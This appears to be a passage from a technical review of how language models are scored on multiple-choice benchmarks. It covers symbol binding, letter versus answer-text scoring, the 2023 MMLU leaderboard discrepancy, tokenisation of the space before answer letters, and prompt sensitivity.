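The options in the greenhouse question, pizza, lollipops and French beans, can be listed in six orders. A model that picks French beans in four of them and pizza in two has a PPA of 4/6, or 0.67. A model that always answers A picks each option twice, because each comes first in two of the six orders, so its PPA is 2/6, or 0.33. GPT-3 behaved like the second model in the two orders that Robinson and colleagues describe. It chose A when the list began with pizza and again when they reversed the list to begin with French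 beans, so a tester who used only the reversed list would have marked it right.

With n options, PPA can't fall below 1/n, and a model that always gives the same letter scores exactly that. Random guessing gives a higher PPA, about 35% with four options, because one option usually gets picked more often than the others by chance. A PPA near 25% therefore suggests that the model keeps choosing the same letter rather than guessing at random.

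The researchers compared models with 1.5 to 178 billion parameters on 100 OpenBookQA questions. Codex and the largest InstructGPT were highly consistent, and GPT-3 had roughly half their PPA. GPT-2, a smaller InstructGPT and CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 further trained on code, all scored close to 25%. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised PPA across the models.

Size seems to matter, since the large InstructGPT did far better than the small one. Further training matters too, because Codex and the large InstructGPT both started from GPT-3's weights and did better than GPT-3. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps models learn binding, because programs constantly use names and index numbers to stand for other things. But CodeParrot was hardly more consistent than GPT-2, so training on code is not enough by itself.

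PPA ignores accuracy, so a model that picks the same wrong option in every order scores 100%. A model that connects letters with options perfectly can still score below 100%, because when the order changes it may switch between two options it finds almost equally likely.

### Separating format from knowledge

Using questions that every model can answer avoids that problem. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, built such a test from the colours of familiar objects. The prompt contains the fact that corn is yellow, a question about corn's colour, and four colours, including yellow, labelled A to D. All the models they tested scored 100% when they could write the colour itself, so any errors in choosing a letter had to come from the format.

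The researchers put the correct option in each of the four places and repeated the test with the labels Q, Z, R, X and 1, 2, 3, 4, for a total of 12 prompts per question. A model that always gives the same label scores 25%. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Many were perfect or nearly perfect on the colour questions, even with their worst set of labels, but did much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. For those models, a low MMLU score reflects the difficulty of the questions more than an inability to use letters.

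### From option to letter inside the model

These models are transformers, which process a prompt in layers. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while components called MLPs work on one token's state at a time. The hidden state at the last token determines the logits for the next token.

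Researchers can use activation patching to find which parts of a model are involved in choosing the letter. They run the model on two prompts with different correct letters, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes to the first prompt's letter. If it does, that component carries information that helps determine the letter.

Lieberum and colleagues used this method on the largest Chinchilla, with questions from six MMLU subjects on which it did particularly well. Their account of how the model produces the letter has four steps:

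1. While the network processes the options, the hidden state at each letter comes to carry the letter's identity and, roughly, its place in the list.
2. At the last token of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the correct option and bring information about it forward. The most important is in layer 24 of 80.
3. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching letter.
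4. These heads copy the letter's identity to the output, which raises its logit. Other heads may then amplify the result.

The heads that most directly raise the correct letter's logit attend to the option letters rather than to the correct option's text. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at the letter C can hold information about the options before it but not about the text of option C, which comes after it. Most of the information about which option is right must therefore reach the last token by another route.

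In Chinchilla, 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs supplied 80% of the direct positive contribution to the correct letter's logit. Patching all 45 recovered most of the model's accuracy on the new correct letter. This is good evidence that these components pass on the choice, but not that they make it, since they lie near the end of the process.

The correct-letter heads partly track an option's place in the list, but some of their mechanism is specific to the letters A, B, C and D. The researchers could reduce the signals these heads use to match letters with options to three dimensions without harming performance. They then tested the reduced signals on altered prompts. Changing the punctuation between options made little difference. With random capital letters as labels, the reduced signals recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla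 itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

Wiegreffe and colleagues located the choice more precisely in smaller open models. They took two versions of a question with the correct option in different positions and swapped the whole hidden state at the last token between them, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, the swap changed the answer decisively from layer 24 of 32 onward. A single attention head in layer 24 was responsible for the effect.

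The letter becomes probable only in later layers. The researchers applied the network's output step to the hidden state after each layer to see which tokens would be most probable if processing stopped there. The chosen letter gained most in layers 26 and 29. Attention heads widened the gap between the chosen letter and the other three, while MLPs raised the scores of all four together.

When the researchers swapped states between a prompt with letters and one with numbers, keeping the correct option in the same place, the critical layer was 29 instead of 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the option's place in the list and layer 29 encodes its symbol. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

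This work also helps to explain why option mass can change without a similar change in accuracy. With three examples in the prompt, the late layers gave nearly all the probability to the chosen letter. Without examples they did not, although accuracy was similar. The examples had more effect on how strongly Olmo favoured answering with a letter than on which letter was most probable.

Patching only the last token could miss a choice the model made earlier in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, therefore examined the line break after the final option, before the prompt asks for an answer. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on hidden states from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. In the middle layers, the probes could predict from that position which option the model would choose.

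Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in order. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's place but no longer its letter. At the words that ask for the answer, probes in the late layers identified the letter but no longer the place. The models seem to select a place in the list first and then retrieve its letter, which fits the findings on Chinchilla and Olmo. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues also changed the hidden states along the directions the probes had found, and report that the results support the same two stages.

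All three groups mostly studied models that do the task well, so their work explains success better than failure. Patching can also mislead, because later components may compensate for a change. The two Chinchilla components with the largest direct effect on the letter had a much smaller total effect, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. They also did not study how the model knows which option is correct.

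### Size, training and the choice of format

Symbol binding can appear quite suddenly during training. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved versions of the base Olmo 7B on the colour questions and found that accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some of these versions still did badly on harder datasets. The gap between the letters' logits kept widening long after the model began to rank the letters correctly.

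The same change appears on MMLU. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, followed an earlier release of Olmo 7B and found that its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its answer-text score rose from early in training. A developer who looked only at the letter score would have seen no progress during that period. The letter score then overtook the answer-text score, which levelled off.

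OLMES is a proposed standard for testing base models. It fixes the prompts, uses five hand-picked examples, scores each task by answer letter and by answer text, and keeps the better result. Its developers applied it to 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, the weaker models generally scored near chance by letter but above chance by answer text. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% by letter but 69.0% by answer text.

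The choice of format can hide real differences between models. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B have nearly the same published scores on ARC Challenge, 59.4% and 60.2%, when scored by the probability of the answer texts. When scored by the answer letter under OLMES, they get 67.3% and 79.3%. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B, and both that score and the 60.2% can appear as "25-shot ARC Challenge".

This still causes confusion. In *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*, a user named yixinsong asked why EleutherAI's program gave a different MMLU score from Hugging Face's for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A member of Hugging Face's team replied that the team had scored whole answers instead of single letters.

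Size alone doesn't determine which format gives a model the higher score. On ARC Challenge, StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored higher with answer letters than with answer text, while Falcon 7B did the reverse. On MMLU, the earlier of two Olmo 7B releases scored higher with answer text (40.5%) and the later one with letters (54.4%). Both releases are the same size, so the difference must come from training.

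Keeping the better score avoids penalising a model for a format it can't use. But taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to favour lucky results, especially when the two are close. It can also mean comparing a weak model's answer-text score with a strong model's letter score. Publishing both scores would avoid this.

The right format depends on the task as well as the model. *Models Know Models Best* compares scoring by letter with scoring by answer text for 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with no examples in the prompt. It scores each answer text by its average log-probability per token. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

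| Benchmark | Answer texts | Letters | Letters minus answer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 41.5 | 77.8 | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7 | 69.4 | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9 | 73.5 | +29.6 |
| ARC Easy | 62.6 | 89.1 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 40.1 | 63.6 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 65.6 | 58.1 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 78.0 | 60.3 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8 | 34.4 | −36.4 |

Models scored higher by letter on question-answering tests and higher by answer text on tests of continuing a passage or completing a sentence. Weak symbol binding can't be the whole explanation, because the same models scored well by letter on ARC. The researchers suggest that continuing a passage is closer to what the models learned in training. Adding up to ten examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps but often didn't close them. In the OLMES results, which used five examples, the strongest models did about as well by letter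 as by answer text even on HellaSwag, a test of continuing a passage.

The researchers also trained a classifier to choose a format for each question. This raised average accuracy over using the better format for the whole test by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. However, according to their description, the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. If a model often answers A, the classifier can choose the letter format when A is correct and the answer-text format otherwise, which raises the score without any better judgement by the model. With the classifier, Qwen3 0.6B reached 81.2% on WinoGrande, ten points more than the much larger Qwen3 8B. This looks more like the effect of leaked answers than hidden ability. The comparison of formats in the table doesn't depend on the classifier.

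Developers often care less about a model's exact score than about which of several training datasets is best. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), Qian, Samuel and colleagues at the University of Oslo studied this with 26 models of 2 billion parameters each. The models had the same design but different training data, in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The researchers consider a testing method good if its scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next.

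They compared testing methods that were identical except for one choice, and counted how often each alternative did better on these three criteria. Scoring answer texts won 76% of its comparisons, and scoring letters won 20%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Letters improved most in ranking consistency, where their win rate rose from 33% to 71%. In Norwegian, the hybrid format, which lists the options without letters, did best for the larger models.

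The researchers call the effect of scale suggestive because they had only three larger models and could compare formats only in Finnish and Norwegian. Their criteria also favor a steady signal, which may not be the most valid. Still, the result for small models matches that of OLMES, and together they make a good case for using answer texts early in training.

In the same study, two plausible testing methods ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was −0.6. Six models make 15 pairs, so the rankings put 3 pairs in the same order and 12 in opposite orders. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first under one method and last under the other.

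Letters alone didn't cause this. One method used answer texts and accuracy, and the other used letters and the unrescaled probability of the correct answer. They also differed in how they adjusted for length, put tasks on a common scale and averaged over them. But combining letters with unrescaled probability is risky for small models. If a model can't tell four options apart, the correct letter gets, on average, a quarter of its option mass. A ranking may then reflect how readily models answer with a letter rather than how much they know.

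### Smooth probabilities and sudden scores

A letter score can jump while the model improves smoothly, because each question flips from wrong to right at a single point. The jump is largest when the same obstacle affects many questions. Suppose a model always adds two logits to A, and its knowledge of the answer adds s logits to the correct letter. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the rescaled probabilities are as follows.

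| s | Probability of correct letter if it is A | Probability if it is B, C or D | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 25% |
| 1.9 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 100% |

Between s = 1.9 and s = 2.1, the average probability rises by only 0.04, but accuracy rises from 25% to 100%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so they reach the threshold at different values of s, and accuracy rises less abruptly. The preference for A also varies from model to model.

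Qian and colleagues found that for the small models, the unrescaled probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons with other ways of computing the score, and accuracy won 6%. For the larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. Once a model is well above chance, more of its questions are near or past the crossing point, and accuracy tracks its progress better.

Some jumps do not come from all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test, during training. Even continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds something similar in models trained to add numbers. Training the same model repeatedly from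 different random starting points produced separate clusters of results, even on a continuous measure. Addition is very different from MMLU, but the result shows that abrupt differences in ability can be real.

Late symbol binding would explain a threshold on MMLU. A model that can't connect options with letters gives the correct letter an average rescaled probability of 0.25, however much it knows. A smoother score for the letters can't detect that knowledge, but a different test format can. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports a related pattern in two other kinds of task, analogies and word prediction. In both, the less demanding way of testing Olmo 7B showed higher performance earlier in training.

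### Training on multiple-choice questions

If connecting letters with options is a separate skill, a developer could raise letter scores by training on multiple-choice questions without teaching the model much else. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites a finding that adding such questions to the training data greatly improved MMLU accuracy but did not improve results on tasks in other formats. The paper therefore scores MMLU by answer text in its main experiments.

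They also compared MMLU scores with how well each model compresses text, which depends on how accurately it predicts the next token. Answer-text scores followed compression much more closely than letter scores did, which suggests that letter scores depend on something besides general skill at modelling language. But answer-text scores might follow compression because both depend on the probability of ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that answer-text scoring measures knowledge better.

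Lieberum and colleagues think symbol binding, the ability to connect letters with options, appears only in large models because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network. If so, a small model with enough practice should also be able to use letters, and its score will depend on how much practice its developer gave it.

*The Fine Line* (2024) lists DeepSeek 7B scores from successive points in training that illustrate the difference between learning a format and learning facts. Between 800 billion and 1,000 billion training tokens, MMLU rose from 30.1% to 38.6%, while TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, barely changed, from 33.2% to 32.8%. If MMLU was scored by letter probabilities, as it usually is, much of that rise may have come from the model getting better at using the format. Between 1,600 billion and 1,800 billion tokens,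 both scores rose, MMLU from 42.0% to 48.0% and TriviaQA from 39.5% to 45.3%, which looks more like a gain in knowledge.

The objection is strongest when a tester compares models with different amounts of practice. In the formula above, raising b from 0.5 to 1 lifts the score of a model with k = 0.80 from 52.5% to 80% without adding knowledge. The new score is a better estimate of what that model knows, but the model's lead over an unpractised one is misleading. Practice may also teach a model to exploit clues in the options, and *Models Know Models Best* cites evidence that models can score surprisingly well with the question partly or entirely removed. A tester who suspects either effect can run the colour questions, which test only the use of letters, and check whether answer-text scores or written answers have also improved.

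## Prompt wording, spaces and software differences

Two testers can give the same model the same MMLU questions and get different scores, because they may differ in how they word the prompt, which tokens' probabilities they read and which scoring rule they use. These differences sometimes change which model ranks first.

### The 2023 leaderboard dispute

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard took its scores from EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, while Meta had adapted the code that Hendrycks and colleagues released with the test. To find the cause, Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs: the original code, the harness as of January 2023, and HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a testing program from Stanford.

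The prompts were nearly the same. All three programs gave the model five solved examples and listed the options with letters. The original code opened with a line naming the subject and put no label before the question. HELM kept the subject line, with an extra space, and added the label "Question:". The harness left out the subject line and added the labels "Question:" and "Choices:".

The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate an answer and marked it right only if it matched the correct letter, so a model that began with another word got no credit. The harness added up the log-probabilities of each option's letter and text, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", and chose the option with the highest total. The table gives accuracy in percent.

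| Model | Original code (letters) | HELM (generated letter) | Harness (letter and answer text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

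Falcon 40B ranked first with the harness but third with the other two programs, behind LLaMA 65B and LLaMA 30B. The three weakest models scored close to chance when they had to answer by letter but 33% to 35% with the harness, which fits weak symbol binding.

Most of the disagreement must come from the harness's scoring rather than from prompt wording. The original code and HELM also used different prompts, but their scores were never more than 2.4 points apart.

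A fault in the harness also lowered LLaMA's scores. In the leaderboard forum discussion *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user attributed the fault to how the harness split the prompt and answer into tokens, and estimated that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. The fault seemed to affect only LLaMA models, which would help explain why LLaMA 30B lost 12.7 points with the harness while Falcon 40B lost 3.1.

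Volunteers corrected the tokenisation and rewrote the harness's MMLU test to follow the original code. The forum user reported 63.7% for LLaMA 65B after the correction, in line with Meta's paper. Hugging Face then reran the models and updated the leaderboard.

Accounts of the old scoring rule differ. Hugging Face says it scored the letter followed by the answer. In another forum discussion, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a commenter who seems to belong to the harness's team says it scored only the answer, for example "4" instead of "B". In either case, the wording of the options affected the score.

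The table shows that the order of the models changed. One participant in that discussion argued that it would stay the same because every model got the same prompt, so the absolute numbers didn't matter. The commenter from the harness's side also thought the choice shouldn't matter, but added that if it did, "that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

Hugging Face considered preferring the program with the highest average score, on the grounds that it brings out the most ability, but worried that limiting the answer to four letters might help weak models too much. Its own results give little sign of this, since with five examples in the prompt, the weak models did about as well when they had to generate the letter themselves.

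### The same prompt under different scoring rules

The three programs in the leaderboard case differed in both prompt and scoring rule, so the case can't exactly separate the effects of the two. *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompts the same and changed only the scoring rule. It tested three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B with no examples in the prompt. One rule, from the testing program OpenCompass, compares the answer letters. The other three score the letter and answer text together, using the raw total, the average per token or the average per character.

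On MMLU, all four models scored highest by letter. Mistral 7B scored 61.8% by letter, 58.2% by the raw total, 54.1% by the average per token and 52.5% by the average per character. Llama 2 70B's scores varied less, from 61.4% to 66.5%. The choice of rule changed a model's score by between 5 and 9 points.

The scoring rule also changed the order of the models on OpenBookQA. Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 70B when scored by letter, 64.6% to 61.2%, but lost when scored by the raw total, 54.0% to 65.4%. On a test of 500 questions, the 3.4-point lead by letter could be chance, but the change between the two rules is too large to be chance.

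Two of the other results need more caution. On HellaSwag, the scores attributed to letters are within 1.1 points of those from the average per token for every model, which suggests that OpenCompass scored whole endings instead of letters. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all four models scored between 22.9% and 25.1% by letter. Llama 2 70B reached 50.8% on the same questions by the raw total, and it could clearly use letters on MMLU, so a fault in the MedQA set-up seems more likely than an inability to use letters.

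### What testing programs do now

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness can now run the same test in several ways. According to its *Prompt Formats* guide, the tester can choose letters, answer texts or generated answers by adding a word to the command. That word sets the layout, the spacing and the scoring rule, so a paper that reports scores from the harness should also state which format it used.

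Many current MMLU scores are not based on letter probabilities, because other programs have the model write its answer. HELM still does this, with the same simple prompts for all models, according to *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024). Stanford AIMS Lab documents a version of MMLU for Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the whole reply must be "ANSWER:" and a letter. EvalScope, another open program, has the model think step by step and put the same phrase on the last line.

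The service a tester uses to access a model also limits the choice of scoring method. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* guide, the harness can run multiple-choice tests by log-probability only through services that continue a text, not those that accept only a list of chat messages. A tester who uses a chat-only service has to score generated answers, even if the published results for rival models are letter scores.

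### The space before the letter

A tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, usually attaches the space in "Answer: D" to the letter, so the last token is " D". A tester can end the prompt at "Answer:" and compare the logits of " A", " B", " C" and " D", or include the space in the prompt, as "Answer: ", and compare those of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The finished text looks the same either way, but the model processes different tokens and the tester reads different logits.

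*Mind the Gap* found that published papers and testing programs were split between the two conventions. Lighteval, Hugging Face's testing program, used both, depending on the dataset.

There are reasonable arguments both for putting the space in the prompt and for joining it to the letter. If the space is in the prompt, the scored token "D" is the same token that labels option D in the list, which might make it easier to match the two. The study compared the embeddings of " D" and "D" in Llama 3.1, which are the lists of numbers by which the model represents them, and found a similarity of about 0.6, where identical tokens score 1. The argument for joining the space to the letter is that the tokeniser normally splits such text this way, so the model has mostly seen that form.

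The researchers tested 15 open models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, without examples in the prompt. Joining the space to the letter raised accuracy for all 15. The increases ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral 7B to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 13 of the gains were statistically significant. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in percent.

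| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space joined | ECE, space in prompt | ECE, space joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 | 58.0 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.4 | 57.8 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
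| Mistral 7B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored highest of the 15 models when the space was in the prompt, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored highest when the space was joined to the answer letter. The two were less than a point apart both times, which partly explains why the ranking changed. Still, a comparison that used a different method for each model could easily rank the wrong one higher, because some models gain much more than others from joining the space to the letter.

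Calibration improved for 12 of the 15 models. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error fell by more than three quarters, though its accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. The instruction-tuned version's calibration error was 20% with either convention, so joining the space doesn't fix the miscalibration that comes with tuning.

The study found the same trend on five more datasets (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions). It reports the largest gain as 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. That figure may belong to TruthfulQA instead, because the detailed results show the same model rising from 63.3% to 75.0% there, also a gain of 11.7 points. Either way, the effect can be much larger than on MMLU, even for the largest model in the study.

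Llama 3.1 8B also did better with the space joined to the answer letter in all five other languages tested, with gains from 2.3 points in German to 4.3 in Chinese. Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered mostly removed the difference in accuracy, perhaps because the reasoning had already made the answer clear. The scores were then 69.6% and 70.1%, and the difference was not significant.

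The study's recommendation to join the space to the letter is well supported by its results for open models of this size, but the researchers didn't test why the joined form works better.

The prompt printed in a paper may not show which convention the tester used. The MMLU paper prints a space after "Answer:", but *Mind the Gap* lists it among the papers that join the space to the letter. The prompt that Hugging Face reproduced from the original code ends at the colon, as that listing implies. Typesetting can easily add or remove a space at the end of a line, so the code is more reliable than the printed prompt.

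The lm-evaluation-harness guide *Your First Task* explains that the program inserts a space between the prompt and the answer by default, and warns users not to add their own. *Source code for eval_framework.tasks.task_style*, from the German AI company Aleph Alpha's testing program, also scores " A" and " B" with the space attached.

However, the harness drops its default space when the tester applies a chat template, because the template handles the spacing between the prompt and the answer. The scored token is then "D" at the start of the assistant's reply. A tester who uses a template for an instruction-tuned model but not for its base model therefore scores different tokens for the two. *Mind the Gap* avoided this by starting the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which let it compare both conventions on both kinds of model.

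### Labels, layout and worked examples

*Mind the Gap* also varied the prompt layout for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the model's MMLU accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Space in prompt | Space joined |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with labels such as "A." | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.1 | 64.2 |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| A space before each letter in the list | 61.9 | 63.3 |
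| Options before the question | 44.5 | 48.0 |
| Standard, with five solved examples | 63.9 | 65.8 |

Using parentheses or numbers changed the score by less than a point when the space was in the prompt. Numbers scored the same under both conventions because Llama 3.1's tokeniser never joins a space to a digit, so the tester reads the same token each time. The choice of symbols can still affect which options a model prefers.

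Adding a space before each letter in the list tests the argument about matching tokens. The label in the list then becomes " D", which matches the scored token when the space is joined to the letter. If matching helped, accuracy in that column should have risen, but it fell from 63.9% to 63.3%. In the other column, the change removed the match and accuracy rose slightly. For this model at least, matching the tokens seems to matter less than tokenizing the text in the usual way. OLMES treats the match as important, so it may be emphasizing the wrong detail.

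Putting the options before the question caused by far the largest loss, lowering accuracy by about 16 or 17 points. This is probably because the model processes the options before it has seen the question, so its hidden states at the options can't represent which one is correct. The model then has to do more of the work of identifying the answer in the few tokens after the question.

Adding five solved examples raised the score by about two points, whether the space was joined to the answer letter or separate. Accuracy was still 1.9 points higher with the space joined, even though the examples used the same spacing as the tested question.

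Long examples can make the result depend on how much text the model can take in. The developer who ran MMLU for the LLaMA paper wrote in the forum discussion that adding the five examples made some prompts too long for the model, so the software cut off the beginning. Another participant pointed out that software must cut from the beginning, because cutting from the end would remove the question.

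### Adding up equivalent tokens

A model may divide its probability for one letter among several tokens, such as "A", " A" and "a". One remedy is to add these up before comparing the options. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) used this method in a competition on whether statements about an image are true. For true/false questions, the system counted "True", "true", "TRUE" and the versions with a leading space as one answer. If S is the set of tokens that stand for an answer and x is the prompt, the score is

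ℓ(S | x) = log Σ P(s | x),

where the sum runs over the tokens s in S. When the model had to pick one of three statements, the system pooled the tokens for each option number in the same way.

Adding up the tokens can change the answer. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities, which are invented.

| Option | With space | Without space | Lower case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
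| B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

A tester who reads only the tokens with a space records A, while one who adds up all three records B.

Adding the probabilities of "D" and " D" protects a tester who would otherwise have looked up the wrong token. If the prompt ends at "Answer:" and the program looks up only "D", it reads the probability of a form that rarely follows a colon in ordinary text. The tester must still choose whether to end the prompt with a space.

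The total for option A can also be too high, because "A" is a word in English, unlike B, C and D. A model about to write "A protein carries glucose into the cell" gives probability to the same token as a model choosing option A. Including the lower-case "a" makes the problem worse, so a tester should check whether pooling mainly raises the total for A.

### Instructions and the range across prompts

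Most of these experiments changed one detail at a time. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how much accuracy varies when the whole prompt changes. They gave small open models five versions of the prompt for each of five tests, with the same 500 questions every time. The versions differed in wording, in where the instruction appeared, and in whether they included three solved examples, gave an explicit instruction, or asked the model to reason first. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured accuracy from the text the models generated, so their accuracy figures are not letter scores, but they used letter probabilities to measure confidence.

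The researchers found that when the input was a single sentence, moving the instruction away from it lowered accuracy. On AG News, where the model sorts news stories by topic, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 27.6%. Across five models, on AG News and a test of whether film reviews are positive, accuracy fell in all ten cases, by between 6 and 47 percentage points.

The effect was much smaller on lettered questions. Accuracy changed by −6.3 to +4.3 points on ARC Challenge and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. The researchers suggest that a long question makes the task clear by itself, but they didn't test this. The prompts for these two tests changed the instruction's wording as well as its position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

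Karmakar and Chatterjee also calculated each model's spread, the gap between its best and worst accuracy across the four prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. On ARC Challenge, the spread was 4.6 points for Phi-4-mini, 4.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 37.0 for Gemma 3 4B. A model's spread could differ widely between tests. Qwen 2.5 7B's was 18.8 points on MMLU-Pro, while Mistral 7B's was 10.4 on ARC Challenge and 1.4 on MMLU-Pro.

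The widest spread on ARC Challenge, 56.8 points, came from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason in writing. The program stopped each answer after 32 tokens, so this model may often have reached the limit before giving a letter. The narrowest spreads also need careful interpretation. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about four points, and comparing the best and worst of four results increases the effect of chance on the spread.

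Larger models were not reliably steadier. Across ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, the correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, depending on the test, and was never statistically significant. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a tester can't assume that a larger model in this range will be less sensitive to the prompt.

An error by the study's researchers shows how much the marking program can affect scores. When they asked five models to reason before answering, average accuracy on ARC Challenge fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below chance. The program checked for the letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, but the models put it elsewhere. The researchers then added "Final answer:" to the same replies and forced each model to give one letter, which raised the average to 80.8%.

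In the same study, two common ways of calculating confidence gave very different values for expected calibration error (ECE). One uses the raw probability of the chosen letter, and the other rescales it over the permitted letters. Across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, the two values differed by an average of 14.9 points. Part of this difference came from an inconsistency in how the study identified the model's answer, but the average was still 11.4 points after that was removed. The difference is large when the option mass is low.

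*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in testing, cites even larger effects of formatting, in which subtle changes to prompts with solved examples moved Llama 2 13B's score by up to 76 points. It adds that larger models, more examples and instruction tuning do not remove the problem. The 76-point difference is a worst case. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, ordinary changes such as parentheses or a joined space moved the score by less than three points, and only putting the options first lowered it substantially.

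The problem extends to questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) kept the task and testing procedure the same and varied details of the prompt that shouldn't affect its meaning, to see how the ranking of models changed. The concern is that a ranking can't reflect what models can do in general if it depends on one arbitrary format.

According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Sclar and colleagues recommended in 2024 that testers report how much the score varies across plausible formats instead of using one prompt. This requires a full run for each format. The range also depends on which formats the tester considers plausible. Llama 3.1 8B would look far less reliable if the tester included prompts with the options first.

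### What a report must state

*EvalSafetyGap* asks studies to publish at least the exact prompt, the settings for generating text, the rule for ordering the questions, the number of prompts tried and the way their results were combined. Letter scoring needs some further details. To make a letter score reproducible, a report should state:

- the full prompt, including line breaks, any instruction or subject line, and whether it ends in a space;
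- the chat template, if there is one, and any words placed at the start of the model's reply;
- the exact tokens read for each letter, and whether the tester added up several forms;
- the number of solved examples, their text and order, and what the software does when a prompt is too long;
- the order of the options, and whether it is the same for every model;
- whether confidence uses raw or rescaled probabilities, if the report includes calibration;
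- the way the scores for separate subjects are combined;
- the name and exact version of the testing program, the numerical precision and the hardware.

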